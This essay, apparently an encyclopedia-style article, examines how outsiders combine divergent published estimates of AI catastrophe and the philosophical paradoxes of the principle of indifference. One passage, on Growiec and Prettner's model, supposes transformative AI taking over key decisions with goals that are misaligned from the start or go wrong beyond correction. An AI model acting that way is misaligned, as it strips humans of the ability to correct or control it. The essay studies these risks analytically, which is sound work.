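# Indifference priors and splitting the difference in estimates of AI catastrophe

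## What it means to split the difference on AI catastrophe

Estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe range from 0% to nearly 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists twelve published estimates. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gives 0%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, gives less than 0.01%. Yoshua Bengio, another neural network pioneer, gives 20%. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gives more than 95%, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives 99.9%. Most of these people know the field well. The list doesn't define the harm or specify a deadline for any of the estimates.

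People who need to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe but have no settled view often split the difference. They give alarmed and sceptical views equal weight, or choose a number somewhere in the middle. This is sometimes sensible, but "splitting the difference" can mean several calculations, which give different answers.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has had to form a view as an outsider. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he did not know how much he ought to worry. He knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him, and that in some circles a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years is not an extreme position. He also argues that the size of the risk matters because cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million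 lives in expectation, a thousandth of everyone alive. That reduction is possible only if the risk is at least 0.1% to begin with, and LeCun's figure is lower than that.

### What kind of number this is

Each of these estimates is a credence, which is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. A person whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.2 is as confident that it will rain as they would be of drawing a red ball from a bag of two red balls and eight white ones. P(doom) is the informal name for a person's credence in an AI catastrophe.

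Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that human extinction through AI offers neither a set of comparable past events nor a theory from which to calculate its probability. By contrast, insurers have the records of many similar drivers when they estimate a driver's risk of an accident, and astronomers can work out the chance of a giant asteroid strike from the thousands of small ones they have observed. Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasters of AI extinction must rely on judgment, and conclude that governments should not base policy on it. One can accept their description without their conclusion, since a credence need not rest on a count of past cases and some guesses are better informed than others. But the description matters for splitting the difference, because someone who averages two P(doom) figures usually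 can't say how the estimates go wrong, as they usually could with two instrument readings.

"AI catastrophe" here is a general term for very large harm caused by AI, and people use it for different outcomes. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The choice of definition can more than double one person's estimate, so two people who quote different figures may not actually disagree. Grey and Segerie list the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano at 46%. That figure comes from his 2023 essay *My views on "doom"*, where it is his estimate of the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of mass human death over the same period at about 20%.

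Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) sets this beside forecasts from a project that uses AI systems to estimate the chance of specific harms by specific dates. Those systems put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. The definitions differ, but the figures can still be compared because extinction would involve more than a billion deaths. Anyone who gives extinction by 2036 more than a 10% chance must therefore give a billion deaths by 2050 more than a 10% chance too. So Hubinger and the forecasting systems disagree by a factor of at least two, and the difference in definitions doesn't explain the gap.

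### Priors, evidence and odds

A prior is a person's credence before considering a given body of evidence. Updating means moving from the prior to a new credence, and the arithmetic is easiest in odds. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a credence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 50% is 1 to 1.

Suppose a visitor thinks there is a 20% chance that a museum is closed today. She arrives and finds the car park empty. She reckons that the car park would be empty 90% of the time if the museum were closed and 15% of the time if it were open, so the sight is six times as likely on the first supposition. Updating means multiplying the odds by that six:

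1 to 4, times 6, gives 6 to 4, which is a credence of 60%.

The multiplier (90% divided by 15%) measures how strongly the evidence bears on the claim. Evidence that is equally likely whether or not the claim is true has a multiplier of 1 and does not change the claim's probability.

The same arithmetic shows how people can agree about the evidence and still disagree widely about AI. Suppose two people have priors of 1% and 50%, and both accept that a new finding is three times as likely if the world is headed for catastrophe as if it isn't. The sceptic's odds rise from 1:99 to 3:99, or about 3%, while the other person's rise from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%. Both have updated correctly, but it would take much more evidence to bring their estimates close together. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI forecasts mostly reflect people's priors in roughly this way, because little evidence exists that could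 change anyone's mind.

### Outcomes, positions and persons

Imagine asking three experts how likely AI is to kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Ana says 1% and Bruno says 3%. Both think of AI as a tool that people will be able to control. Chen, who thinks of advanced AI as an agent that nobody will be able to control, says 80%. A 2025 study cited in *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) found two such camps among AI experts, with low estimates in the "tool" camp and high ones in the "agent" camp.

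An outsider who wants to be even-handed could give equal credence to the two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe. She could instead give equal credence to the two positions, tool and agent, and work out the resulting probability of catastrophe. Or she could give equal weight to the three experts and average their estimates. The last column of the table adds a fourth expert, Dara, who shares the tool view and estimates 2%.

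| What gets equal weight | Calculation | With three experts | With Dara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | half to catastrophe, half to none | 50% | 50% |
| Positions | half to the tool view (average 2%), half to the agent view (80%) | 41% | 41% |
| Persons | plain average of everyone's number | 28% | 21.5% |

Assigning equal credence to each outcome makes no use of expert opinion. It would be justified by evidential symmetry, meaning that the evidence supports neither outcome more than the other. That is a strong claim about the evidence, and the fact that nobody knows what will happen does not establish it. For example, someone who knows nothing about a distant country's politics should still not assign a 50% chance to a revolution there on a given day.

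The estimate also depends on which question is given even odds. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, believes there is about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of the development of smarter-than-human AI, and that what people do over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) says that he is not claiming precision and that he means the number to highlight how many fundamental debates remain open. He gives further arguments for the figure, so it would be unfair to read it as a mere expression of ignorance. But open debates alone do not imply a 50% chance. Suppose catastrophe depends on two independent claims, each as likely to be true as false. Its chance is 25% if both must be true, and 75% if either one is enough.

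Growiec and Prettner supply a worked case with four steps. In their scheme, doom means human extinction or permanent disempowerment, over a period that they leave open. Transformative AI (AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task) must first arrive, and must then take over the key decisions. After that, doom comes about in one of two ways: the AI's goals conflict with human flourishing from the start, or they are sound at first but go wrong later and nobody can correct them. Writing p₁ to p₄ for the chances of arrival, takeover, initial misalignment and later uncorrectable failure, they have

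p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

They call assigning one half to every step the "radically agnostic" setting. It gives 12.5% for the early route and 6.25% for the late one, or about 19% in total. Someone who claims complete ignorance about each step therefore arrives at a much lower probability of catastrophe than someone who claims complete ignorance about the outcome. Both apply the same rule, but to different partitions, which are ways of dividing what might happen into cases that exclude one another and together cover every possibility.

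Giving positions equal credence needs a different defence, namely that the evidence favours neither the tool view nor the agent view. Someone could believe that and still be far from 50% on catastrophe, because each position is a view of how AI works and implies its own probability of catastrophe. Equal credence in two positions gives the same estimate as equal credence in the two outcomes only when the positions' probabilities add up to 100%, as they do for 2% and 98%, or for "it will happen" and "it won't". This overlap is probably why people so easily confuse the two methods. The result also depends on which views count as separate positions. If the outsider recognises a third view, that AI is hard to control but seldom deadly, and that view implies a 20% chance of catastrophe, then giving each of the three views equal credence lowers the estimate from 41% to 34%.

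Adding Dara left the average over positions unchanged but lowered the average over persons by more than six percentage points. That drop looks like a mistake if she merely repeated Ana's argument, but it looks right if she reached her view through her own research, in which case averaging over positions loses information. Giving each person equal weight therefore requires some reason to think that the experts are about equally reliable and that the choice of whom to invite wasn't arbitrary. For example, adding four more people from Chen's institute, all at 80%, would raise the average over persons above 50%.

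### A fair settlement and a well-founded belief

One defence of averaging needs no claim about the experts' reliability. Suppose the original three experts must sign a single report. Each has an equal say, so they average their estimates and the report states 28%. None of them believes that figure, but they may still be right to sign, because the procedure favoured nobody and the commissioning ministry got its report.

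Dietrich and List (2014) open *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* with a similar case, in which a panel of climate experts needs a compromise view to give a government. They argue that one can justify this kind of averaging "procedurally", by how the group treated its members' opinions, but not "epistemically", by whether the resulting number is a good thing to believe given what the members collectively know. *Opinion Pooling*, a survey from Cambridge University Press, also assesses methods of combining opinions by both epistemic and practical goals, and a method can serve one kind of goal well and the other badly.

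Two friends who remember a shared debt as £10 and £30 can settle on £20 and stay friends, but their agreement doesn't show that the debt was £20. With AI estimates, the trouble usually starts when someone who wasn't part of the discussion treats the agreed figure as a finding about the world. A minister who reads "28%" wants to know how likely the disaster is, and she learns rather little about that from the fact that each expert got a fair hearing.

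The argument to moderation is the old fallacy of treating a position as true because it is in the middle. Aikin and Casey (2022), in *Bothsiderism*, describe a closely related error, which is mistaking disagreement on an issue for evidence that a compromise, a suspension of judgment or further discussion is in order. Choosing the middle is tempting because it is often a good estimate when errors fall on both sides of the truth. When many people guess the weight of an ox, some guess high and some low, and much of the error cancels. Whether errors are scattered this way needs checking in each case. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that they are for AI risk, where most forecasters might share the same biases. If everyone errs in the same direction, the truth lies towards one end of the range or outside it.

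The midpoint also moves for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. If estimates range from 1% to 20%, the midpoint is 10.5%. If a third person then says 99% without giving any argument, the midpoint of the range rises to 50%. Anyone who always adopts the midpoint therefore lets other people change their beliefs just by giving a more extreme estimate.

There is also no single midpoint to adopt. Suppose LeCun's figure is 0.01% and Yudkowsky's is 95%, and pretend that they refer to the same event. The average of the two percentages is about 48%, but the geometric mean of the corresponding odds, 1 to 9,999 and 19 to 1, gives a probability of about 4%.

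## The principle of indifference and its paradoxes

The principle of indifference is the rule that possibilities should get equal credence when the evidence favors none of them over the others. Someone who gives catastrophe and no catastrophe 50% each because nobody knows which will happen is applying it to the outcome. In their "radically agnostic" setting, Growiec and Prettner instead applied it to four separate steps. The rule is more than two centuries old, and hardly anyone doubts it for dice and cards. But it leads to contradictions for quantities as simple as the size of a cube, and philosophers still disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong.

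### What the principle requires

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace defined the probability of an event as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all cases, provided that the cases are "equally possible". Two dice can fall in 36 ways, six of which add up to seven, so the probability of a seven is 1/6. Laplace called cases equally possible when people are equally uncertain about them, which builds the principle of indifference into the definition of probability. The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the principle that name in 1921. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, formulates it as the rule that anyone with no grounds for preferring one of several outcomes to any other should believe each of them equally.

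Recent debate mostly concerns a version by the philosopher Roger White, which separates the evidence from the credence. Two claims A and B are evidentially symmetric for a person, written A ≈ B, when she has no more reason to believe A than B and no more reason to believe B than A. White's principle is then

if A ≈ B, then P(A) = P(B),

where P is the credence she ought to have. "Reason" covers everything that bears rationally on the matter, including theory and background knowledge as well as observations. Novack, in *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference*, defends a weaker version, in which a person with symmetric reasons must not lean towards either claim but need not have a numerical credence at all.

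Knowing that six claims are equally probable is enough to assign each a probability of 1/6 only if they form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them must be true. White's formula doesn't specify which partition to use, and the paradoxes arise from that choice.

### Three ways of having no reason to choose

A person can lack a reason to favour A over B because she has no evidence, because her evidence supports both equally, or because she has evidence she cannot compare. People often confuse these cases, since all three feel like not knowing.

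Suppose a person is about to toss a bent coin and can't tell which way it is bent. She has no evidence to go on, and a credence of 50% in heads seems natural. If she then tosses it 1,000 times and sees 500 heads, her credence is again 50%, but new evidence now changes it much less. If she began by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, a single head on the first toss would have raised her credence in another head from 50% to 67%. After the 1,000 tosses, one more head raises it from 50% to 50.05%.

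Incomparable evidence is harder to express as a number. Suppose a historian wants to know which of two politicians wrote an unsigned letter. The handwriting resembles the first man's, but the opinions resemble the second man's, and she has no common scale for weighing the two. She then learns that the paper came from a shop in the first man's town. If the evidence had been exactly balanced, this small clue would have tipped it, but such a clue often leaves her as undecided as before. People who weigh theoretical arguments about AI against the record of earlier technologies may well be in the same position.

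The principle of indifference is a bad guide for the historian because it conflicts with ordinary updating. Before the clue, she had no more reason to believe in one author than the other, so each should get 50%. That is still true after the clue, so each should get 50% again. But the clue plainly favours the first man, and ordinary updating would have moved him above 50%.

### The case for the principle

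The oldest argument for the principle is that credences should rest on reasons. A person with symmetric evidence has no reason to favour A over B or B over A, so a higher credence in either would be arbitrary. Norton regards this as close to a platitude. Shackel (2024), in *Brentano's Solution to Bertrand's Paradox*, goes further and calls the principle a necessary truth. If it were false, two events could have different epistemic probabilities even though we had no epistemic reason to distinguish them, which he thinks makes no sense. With a well-shuffled pack, for example, the king of hearts could be more likely to be drawn than the ace of spades for no reason.

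That argument is persuasive against unequal numbers but less so for equal ones, because a person could also avoid arbitrariness by having no number for either claim. To support equal numbers, the argument must also assume that she needs a precise credence in each claim, a premise Norton rejects.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes gave a more formal argument from relabelling. Suppose someone knows that exactly one of n boxes contains a prize but has no idea which. If the labels on boxes 1 and 2 are swapped, her problem looks the same as before, so she should assign the same probability to whichever box is labelled "1". She can do that only if she considered the two boxes equally probable to begin with. The same argument applies to every pair, so each box has probability 1/n. The reasoning is sound for boxes that differ only in their labels, but the paradoxes mostly concern possibilities that differ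 in other ways.

Novack connects the principle to a wider dispute about whether a body of evidence ever permits more than one attitude. The thesis called Uniqueness holds that it never does. Given two incompatible claims, A and B, a person's total evidence requires her to lean towards A, to lean towards B, or to lean neither way. Novack adds a premise he calls Evenhandedness, which says that when the evidence is symmetric, rationality permits leaning towards A only if it also permits leaning towards B. If both premises hold and the evidence is symmetric, she can't be permitted to lean towards A, because she would then also be permitted to lean towards B, and Uniqueness allows only one attitude. She must therefore lean neither way, which is Novack's version of the principle.

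Anyone who accepts Evenhandedness and rejects the principle must hold that the same evidence sometimes permits a person to lean either way. Many Bayesians are comfortable with that because they think reasonable people can start from different priors. Novack's result therefore won't persuade them to adopt the principle, though it does clarify what they are committed to.

Richard Pettigrew's argument starts from accuracy. A common measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, adds up the squared gaps between a person's credences and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 for the case that turns out true and 0 for every other. Suppose a detective has three suspects and no evidence. If she gives them 1/3 each, her score is (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)², or about 0.67, whoever did it. If she gives them 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, her score is about 0.38 when the first suspect is guilty but about 0.88 when either of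 the others is, so favouring one suspect makes her worst case worse.

This holds for any number of cases. If her credences c₁ to cₙ add up to 1 and case i is true, her score is 1 − 2cᵢ plus the sum of the squared credences. Her score is worst when the true case is the one to which she gave the smallest credence. That credence is at most 1/n, and the sum of squares is at least 1/n, so her worst score is at least 1 − 1/n. Only equal credences reach this minimum. *Accuracy-First Epistemology Without Additivity* (Pettigrew 2022) describes the rule that links this kind of theorem to rationality: a set of credences is irrational if some alternative has a lower worst-case inaccuracy.

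The proof assumes a given list of cases. If two of the suspects are brothers and the detective counts "one of the brothers did it" as a single case, then by the same theorem she should give the third suspect a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3. The theorem doesn't determine which list she should use.

It also requires extreme caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* illustrates this with a bet on the number of stars. One option pays £1 if the number is even and £1,000,000 if it is odd, and the other pays £2 either way. Nearly everyone would take the first, but a person who looks only at the worst case must take the second. Pettigrew has studied less cautious rules that also give weight to better cases, but these permit many different priors if they allow enough choice of weights.

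*Learning is a Risky Business* (2017) raises a different objection, that Pettigrew's indifferent credences rule out learning from experience. Three tosses of a coin can produce eight sequences of heads and tails. If each sequence has a credence of 1/8 and the first two tosses land heads, two sequences remain, one ending in heads and one in tails, and they are still equally probable. The credence in a third head is therefore 1/2, as it was at the start. With longer sequences, it would still be 1/2 after a hundred heads in a row, when most people would suspect that the coin had two heads.

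The philosophers James Hawthorne, Jürgen Landes, Christian Wallmann and Jon Williamson also tried to derive the principle of indifference from the Principal Principle, a rule accepted by nearly all Bayesians that ties a person's credence in an event to what she knows of its objective chance. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) argues that their derivation fails.

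### Chords, wine and cubes

In the simplest paradox, which Norton takes from Keynes, a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and nothing else is known about him. Indifference over the three countries gives France a probability of 1/3. But Ireland and Great Britain together make up the British Isles, and indifference between France and the British Isles gives France 1/2.

Even if the list of three countries is obviously the better one, the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a case in 1889 for which no list is obviously better. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the rim. What is the probability that a chord (a straight line across the circle from rim to rim) chosen at random is longer than a side of the triangle?

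One way to choose a chord is to fix one end on the rim and treat every direction from there as equally likely. Ignoring mirror images, the chord's angle to the tangent (the line that just touches the circle at that point) then ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. The chord is longer than the triangle's side when this angle exceeds 60 degrees, so the probability is 30/90, or 1/3.

Another way is to fix the chord's direction and treat every distance from the centre as equally likely. The chord is longer than the side when it passes within half a radius of the centre, so the answer is 1/2. A third way is to treat every position of the chord's midpoint as equally likely. The chord is longer when the midpoint falls inside a concentric circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

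Wine and water produce the same trouble without any geometry. The mathematician Richard von Mises made the problem famous, and it comes with various numbers. Suppose that a glass contains between a third as much wine as water and three times as much. How likely is it to contain at most twice as much wine as water? If the ratio of wine to water is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1/3 and 3, the answer is

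(2 − 1/3) ÷ (3 − 1/3) = 5/8.

But the ratio of water to wine also lies between 1/3 and 3. The glass contains at most twice as much wine as water exactly when that ratio is at least 1/2, and indifference over it gives

(3 − 1/2) ÷ (3 − 1/3) = 15/16.

Norton thinks this kind of case is the most damaging because swapping the words "wine" and "water" turns each description into the other. With France and the British Isles, a defender can point out that one list has three members and the other has two, but there is no such difference between wine-to-water and water-to-wine.

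The philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagines a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres, and asks how likely the next cube is to have a side of at most 1 centimetre. If every length from 0 to 2 centimetres is equally likely, the answer is 1/2. If every face area from 0 to 4 square centimetres is equally likely, the answer is 1/4, and if every volume from 0 to 8 cubic centimetres is equally likely, it is 1/8. The cubes with sides of at most 1 centimetre are the same cubes that have faces of at most 1 square centimetre and volumes of at most 1 cubic centimetre, so indifference gives a person who knows nothing else about the factory three incompatible credences in the same claim.

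### Looking for the right description

In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2007), Shackel sorts the possible solutions to Bertrand's problem into two strategies. One, which he calls the distinction strategy, is to treat the question as several questions, each with its own correct answer. The other, the well-posing strategy, is to find something that singles out one reading of the question as correct. He argues that no existing attempt at either succeeds.

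The distinction strategy is appealing because spinning a pointer to pick two points on the rim and throwing a dart to pick a midpoint are different procedures, and nobody should expect them to produce the same distribution of chord lengths. *Defusing Bertrand's paradox* similarly argues that the paradox refutes only the assumption that probabilities must stay the same when one relabels the events. That may be right about the mathematics, but it doesn't help someone who wants a single credence and has no idea how the chord was chosen. The distinction strategy gives her three credences to choose from.

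The best-known attempt to single out an answer is Jaynes's *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973). Jaynes imagined someone tossing long straws onto a circle drawn on the floor. Bertrand's question doesn't specify the size of the circle, its exact position or the direction from which the observer looks. Jaynes reasoned that if the question has a definite answer, that answer can't depend on any of them.

Indifference to the observer's direction means that only the distance of the chord's midpoint from the centre matters. Indifference to size then implies that, in a circle of radius R, the probability of a midpoint within a distance r of the centre is (r/R)^q for some fixed q. This rules out the answer 1/3, because the probabilities behind it do not have that form. A chord is longer than the triangle's side when r is less than R/2, so the probability of a longer chord is (1/2)^q, which is 1/2 if q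 = 1 and 1/4 if q = 2. The distribution must also stay the same when the circle shifts slightly. Midpoints spread evenly over one circle (q = 2) will not be spread evenly over a second circle that crosses the same straws slightly to one side. Only q = 1 passes this test, so the answer is 1/2.

Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then tested the formula by standing and tossing broom straws onto a circle five inches across. They sorted the chords from 128 successful tosses into ten groups by length, and the results agreed closely with the formula. The prediction depends on the tossers' poor aim. A person who can barely hit the circle lacks the skill to produce one pattern of chords on it and a different pattern on a circle an inch away. Jaynes pointed out that a precise machine could produce any pattern on a given circle, and he did not believe that ignorance makes events occur equally often.

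Jaynes's derivation is impressive, but it applies to a particular way of choosing chords. His requirements are reasonable for the example in his article, a rain of straws whose positions don't depend on where the circle is. Someone who spins a pointer at the centre of the circle twice to choose two points on the rim has also chosen a chord at random. This method doesn't satisfy his requirements, and a third of the chords it produces are longer than the side.

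Others have tried to correct two of Bertrand's answers so that they agree with the third. The philosopher Franz Brentano favoured 1/4, and argued in a 1915 manuscript that the other two methods neglect how far chords move when rotated around the circle. In Shackel's reconstruction, the correction multiplies the ratio of long to short chords by 1 to 3. Fixing the chords' direction gives a ratio of 1 to 1, which becomes 1 to 3, or a probability of 1/4, as Brentano wanted. But fixing one end gives a ratio of 1 to 2, which becomes 1 to 6, or a probability of 1/7, so the correction adds a fourth answer. Shackel himself rejects 1/4, because the centre of the circle is the midpoint of infinitely many chords (every diameter) and a method that counts midpoints undercounts them. He argues that Bertrand's other two answers, 1/3 and 1/2, can both be made mathematically rigorous.

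Jaynes's method does worse with wine and water. The natural requirement is that swapping the words "wine" and "water" should change nothing. This implies a 50% chance that the glass contains more wine than water, which is sensible. But for the original question, whether there is at most twice as much wine as water, the requirement allows any answer from 50% to 100%. Spreading credence evenly over the logarithm of the ratio gives about 82%, and spreading it evenly over wine's share of the glass, which runs from a quarter to three quarters, gives about 83%. Both satisfy the requirement, but so do other distributions that give very different answers.

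Adding more requirements to get a unique answer can instead rule out every answer. Suppose we know only that a quantity x lies between 0 and 1. Norton considers redescriptions that keep the same range and undo themselves when applied twice, so that neither description has any feature that the other lacks. One replaces x with 1 − x. For this to leave the probabilities unchanged, x must be 50% likely to lie below 0.5. Another replaces x with 1 − √(2x − x²), which requires x to be 50% likely to lie below about 0.29. Together, these requirements give zero probability to values between about 0.29 and 0.5. Norton proves that they also force the probability of all other intervals to zero, so no probability distribution meets both.

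According to Norton, Jaynes made a similar admission about the wine and water problem in the 1973 article, writing that the problem leaves so much unspecified that no solution can respect every invariance. His final book, published in 2003, discusses the same material but omits the admission, although he had still not found a solution.

Jaynes is also the main source of the maximum entropy principle, which many objective Bayesians use in place of indifference. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads probability over the cases, and the rule is to choose the most even distribution that fits what one knows. If one knows only that a die has six faces, the rule gives each face a probability of 1/6. If one also knows that the die's long-run average is 4.5 instead of a fair die's 3.5, it gives a six about 35% and a one about 5%. This is an advantage over the principle of indifference,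 which doesn't give probabilities once the evidence favours some faces over others.

For continuous quantities, the most even distribution still depends on the choice of variable. A distribution that is even over lengths is not even over volumes, so van Fraassen's cubes again give 1/2 or 1/8. Specifying a background distribution against which to measure evenness fixes this, but choosing that background is the original problem. Shackel and the philosopher Darrell Rowbottom concluded that maximum entropy resolves the paradox of Bertrand's chords no better than indifference does. They also found a further paradox of the chords that arises only for maximum entropy.

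Choosing the finest partition doesn't always solve the problem. Keynes tried something close to this when he refused to apply the principle to alternatives that one could merge or subdivide into others. His rule handles the British Isles example, unless one also divides Great Britain into England, Scotland and Wales. It doesn't handle the cubes, because one can always divide a range of sizes further. Even where a finest partition exists, it may be the wrong one to use. The finest partition of three coin tosses is the eight possible sequences, and giving these equal credence makes learning impossible. Suppose that one instead gives equal credence to the four possible numbers of heads (none, one, two or three), and divides each quarter equally among the sequences that produce it. The sequence of three heads then gets 1/4 and the sequence of two heads followed by a tail gets 1/12, so seeing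 two heads raises the credence in heads on the third toss from 1/2 to 3/4.

The philosopher Michael Huemer makes a more promising proposal, to apply the principle to the quantity that explains the others by causing or determining them. This gives clear answers in some cases. Suppose a cube factory has a machine that cuts blocks to a length set by a dial. Then length explains volume, and the chance of a side of at most 1 is 1/2. If the factory instead pours a varying quantity of metal and presses it into a cube, volume explains length, and the chance is 1/8. But van Fraassen's visitor doesn't know which kind of factory she is in. She could give each kind half her credence, which yields 5/16, but then she is applying indifference to a list of possible factories, and somebody else may have a longer list. Norton makes the general point that even if some fact privileges one description, the paradox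 returns for anyone who doesn't know that fact.

### White's defence and its price

White's response to all this is that the principle is innocent. In the square version of van Fraassen's factory, the next plate has a side of between 0 and 2 inches. The visitor judges that she has no more reason to expect a side of 0 to 1 than a side of 1 to 2. She also judges that she has no more reason to expect an area of 0 to 1 square inches than an area of 1 to 2. White shows that these two judgements conflict before anyone mentions credences:

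1. An area of 1 to 2 is symmetric with an area of 0 to 1.
2. An area of 0 to 1 is the same thing as a side of 0 to 1.
3. A side of 0 to 1 is symmetric with a side of 1 to 2.
4. So, if symmetry passes along a chain, an area of 1 to 2 is symmetric with a side of 1 to 2.

The last line can't be right. A side of 1 to 2 inches means an area of 1 to 4 square inches, which includes areas of 2 to 4 as well as 1 to 2, so the visitor has more reason to believe the broader claim. White concludes that at least one of the visitor's judgements of symmetry was false, so the principle never applied to it and did not cause the contradiction.

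This defence is elegant and changes what the paradoxes seem to prove, but it has a serious drawback. The visitor knows nothing about the factory beyond the maximum size, yet White must say that she has more reason to expect one length than another, or one area than another. Novack objects that people who like the principle of indifference usually like a companion principle just as much, which says that someone who knows nothing relevant to two claims has no more reason to believe one than the other. White has to give up that companion principle or find some relevant knowledge that the visitor overlooked. *Impermissive Bayesianism*, an essay on whether evidence fixes a single rational credence, also argues that White's defence fails. Even if the defence succeeds, the principle of indifference loses most of its practical value, because feeling completely ignorant no longer shows that the evidence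 is symmetric.

Novack also attacks the step from line to line. He borrows an example from the philosopher Branden Fitelson, in which a witness has glimpsed a getaway car and the police show her a long row of colour samples. She can't tell any sample from its neighbour, so she has no more reason to think the car matched the first than the second, or the second than the third. Yet she has much more reason to think it matched the first than the thousandth. So evidential symmetry doesn't always seem to pass along a chain. The example is good, but White needs symmetry to pass along the chain only in the square factory, where there are three short links and none depends on telling similar colours apart.

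Martin Smith's answer to White goes further and explains why the chain might break in the factory case itself. "No more reason for A than B, and no more for B than A" is true when the evidence supports the two equally, but also when its support for them can't be compared. Only equal support always passes along a chain. For example, one's reasons to believe that a stranger on a train owns a dog may not be comparable with one's reasons to believe that next year's olive harvest will be poor. The same may be true of one's reasons to believe that she owns a brown dog. But one certainly has more reason to believe that she owns a dog than that she owns a brown dog.

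Under White's principle, every such pair must get equal credence. "Dog" and "brown dog" must then each get the same credence as a poor harvest, and hence the same credence as each other, which is absurd unless one is certain that any dog of hers is brown. Smith concludes that the real conflict is between the principle of indifference and the very idea of incomparable evidence. A defender can insist that evidence always favors one of two claims or supports them exactly equally, which is hard to believe about dogs and olives. Or she can limit the principle to cases of equal support. The limited principle looks safe, but anyone who uses it, including the historian with the unsigned letter, must show that the evidence really is equal, and being unable to choose doesn't show that.

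### Ignorance without a number

Norton reaches the opposite conclusion to White. He keeps the principle of indifference and accepts that the visitor to the factory is as ignorant as she seems, but he rejects the assumption that a probability can represent her ignorance.

His argument is short. Suppose that someone is so ignorant about a man's country that swapping any claim with its denial would make no difference to her. Norton pictures a coded message and two code books, in which each number stands for some claim in one book and for the denial of that claim in the other. If she is ignorant enough, learning that she used the wrong book won't change how strongly she believes what she has decoded. So she believes "he is from the British Isles" exactly as much as "he is not from the British Isles". Suppose also that she never believes a broader claim less than a narrower one that implies it.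 Then

Ireland ≤ British Isles = not British Isles ≤ not Ireland = Ireland,

where each entry stands for her degree of belief. The chain begins and ends with the same claim, so every link must be an equality. She believes all four to the same degree, and the same reasoning covers France, Great Britain and everything else that might or might not be true of the man. These degrees can't be probabilities. Each claim would have to get 1/2, since it matches its own denial, and then France, Ireland and Great Britain would add up to 3/2.

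On this view, the paradoxes come from insisting on turning degrees of belief into fractions, not from indifference itself. France gets the same degree of belief on either list of countries, and the proposition that a cube's side is at most 1 gets the same degree whether one thinks of lengths or volumes.

Norton's ignorant person can't decide much from her degrees of belief. She can't work out what insurance is worth by multiplying a loss by her degree of belief, because the degree isn't a number. She also believes that the man is from Ireland exactly as strongly as she believes that he is from the British Isles, although a bet on the British Isles wins whenever a bet on Ireland does and sometimes when it doesn't. Norton can reply that she may still prefer the better bet, but then her choices depend on something besides her degrees of belief.

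Novack reaches a similar position. He holds that the visitor may lean neither way between an area of 1 to 2 and a side of 0 to 1, and neither way between a side of 0 to 1 and a side of 1 to 2, even though the last claim is broader than the first. This requires him to deny that rational credences always obey the laws of probability, as he acknowledges. He defends the denial with a puzzle about a stranger who has two incompatible claims in mind and won't reveal either. It seems reasonable to lean neither way between each claim and its denial. If Novack and Norton are right, the principle is true but does not justify assigning a probability of 50%.

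### Dice, cards and random draws

In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, a book with the same title as his earlier article, Shackel (2024) favours restricting the principle's domain. He looks to a more general principle about evidence to settle where indifference applies, rather than withdrawing it case by case wherever someone finds a contradiction. Some restriction of this kind seems right. The cases in which nobody has found a contradiction are a good guide to where the boundary lies.

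Norton observes in *Problems for Probability* that we make dice as perfect cubes and roll them with vigour so that each face has an equal probability. His earlier paper distinguishes this kind of physical symmetry from the principle of indifference. We know that every fact about the die that favours a four is matched by one that favours a two, whereas a visitor who knows nothing about a factory has no such knowledge.

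The vigorous roll matters as much as the shape. Suppose a croupier spins a wheel that is half red and half black through between 10 and 20 full turns. If every number of turns in that range is equally likely, the chance of red is 1/2. As with the cubes, one could instead be indifferent over the square of the number of turns. With red as the first half of each turn, the chance is then 49.2%. The same change of variable took the cubes from 50% to 25%, but it hardly matters for the wheel, because red and black alternate so often over the range of possible spins that any reasonably smooth distribution gives each of them about half. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré explained roulette in this way. Jaynes's straws are similar, because the tosser's aim is too poor for its details to affect the result.

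A random draw gives every item the same chance of selection, but it doesn't make every kind of item equally likely. If someone draws one ball blind from a well-shaken bag of 100, each ball has a 1% chance of being drawn, and if 20 of them are red, the chance of red is 20%. A person who has no idea how many balls are red can't infer from the random draw that the chance of red is 50%.

Equal credences can be justified without physical symmetry. Suppose a die is loaded but nobody knows which face it favours. For the first roll, 1/6 for each face is still the right credence, since the faces differ only in their markings and the relabelling argument applies. If that roll is a four, the credence in a four on the second roll should rise above 1/6, whereas for a die known to be fair it should stay at 1/6.

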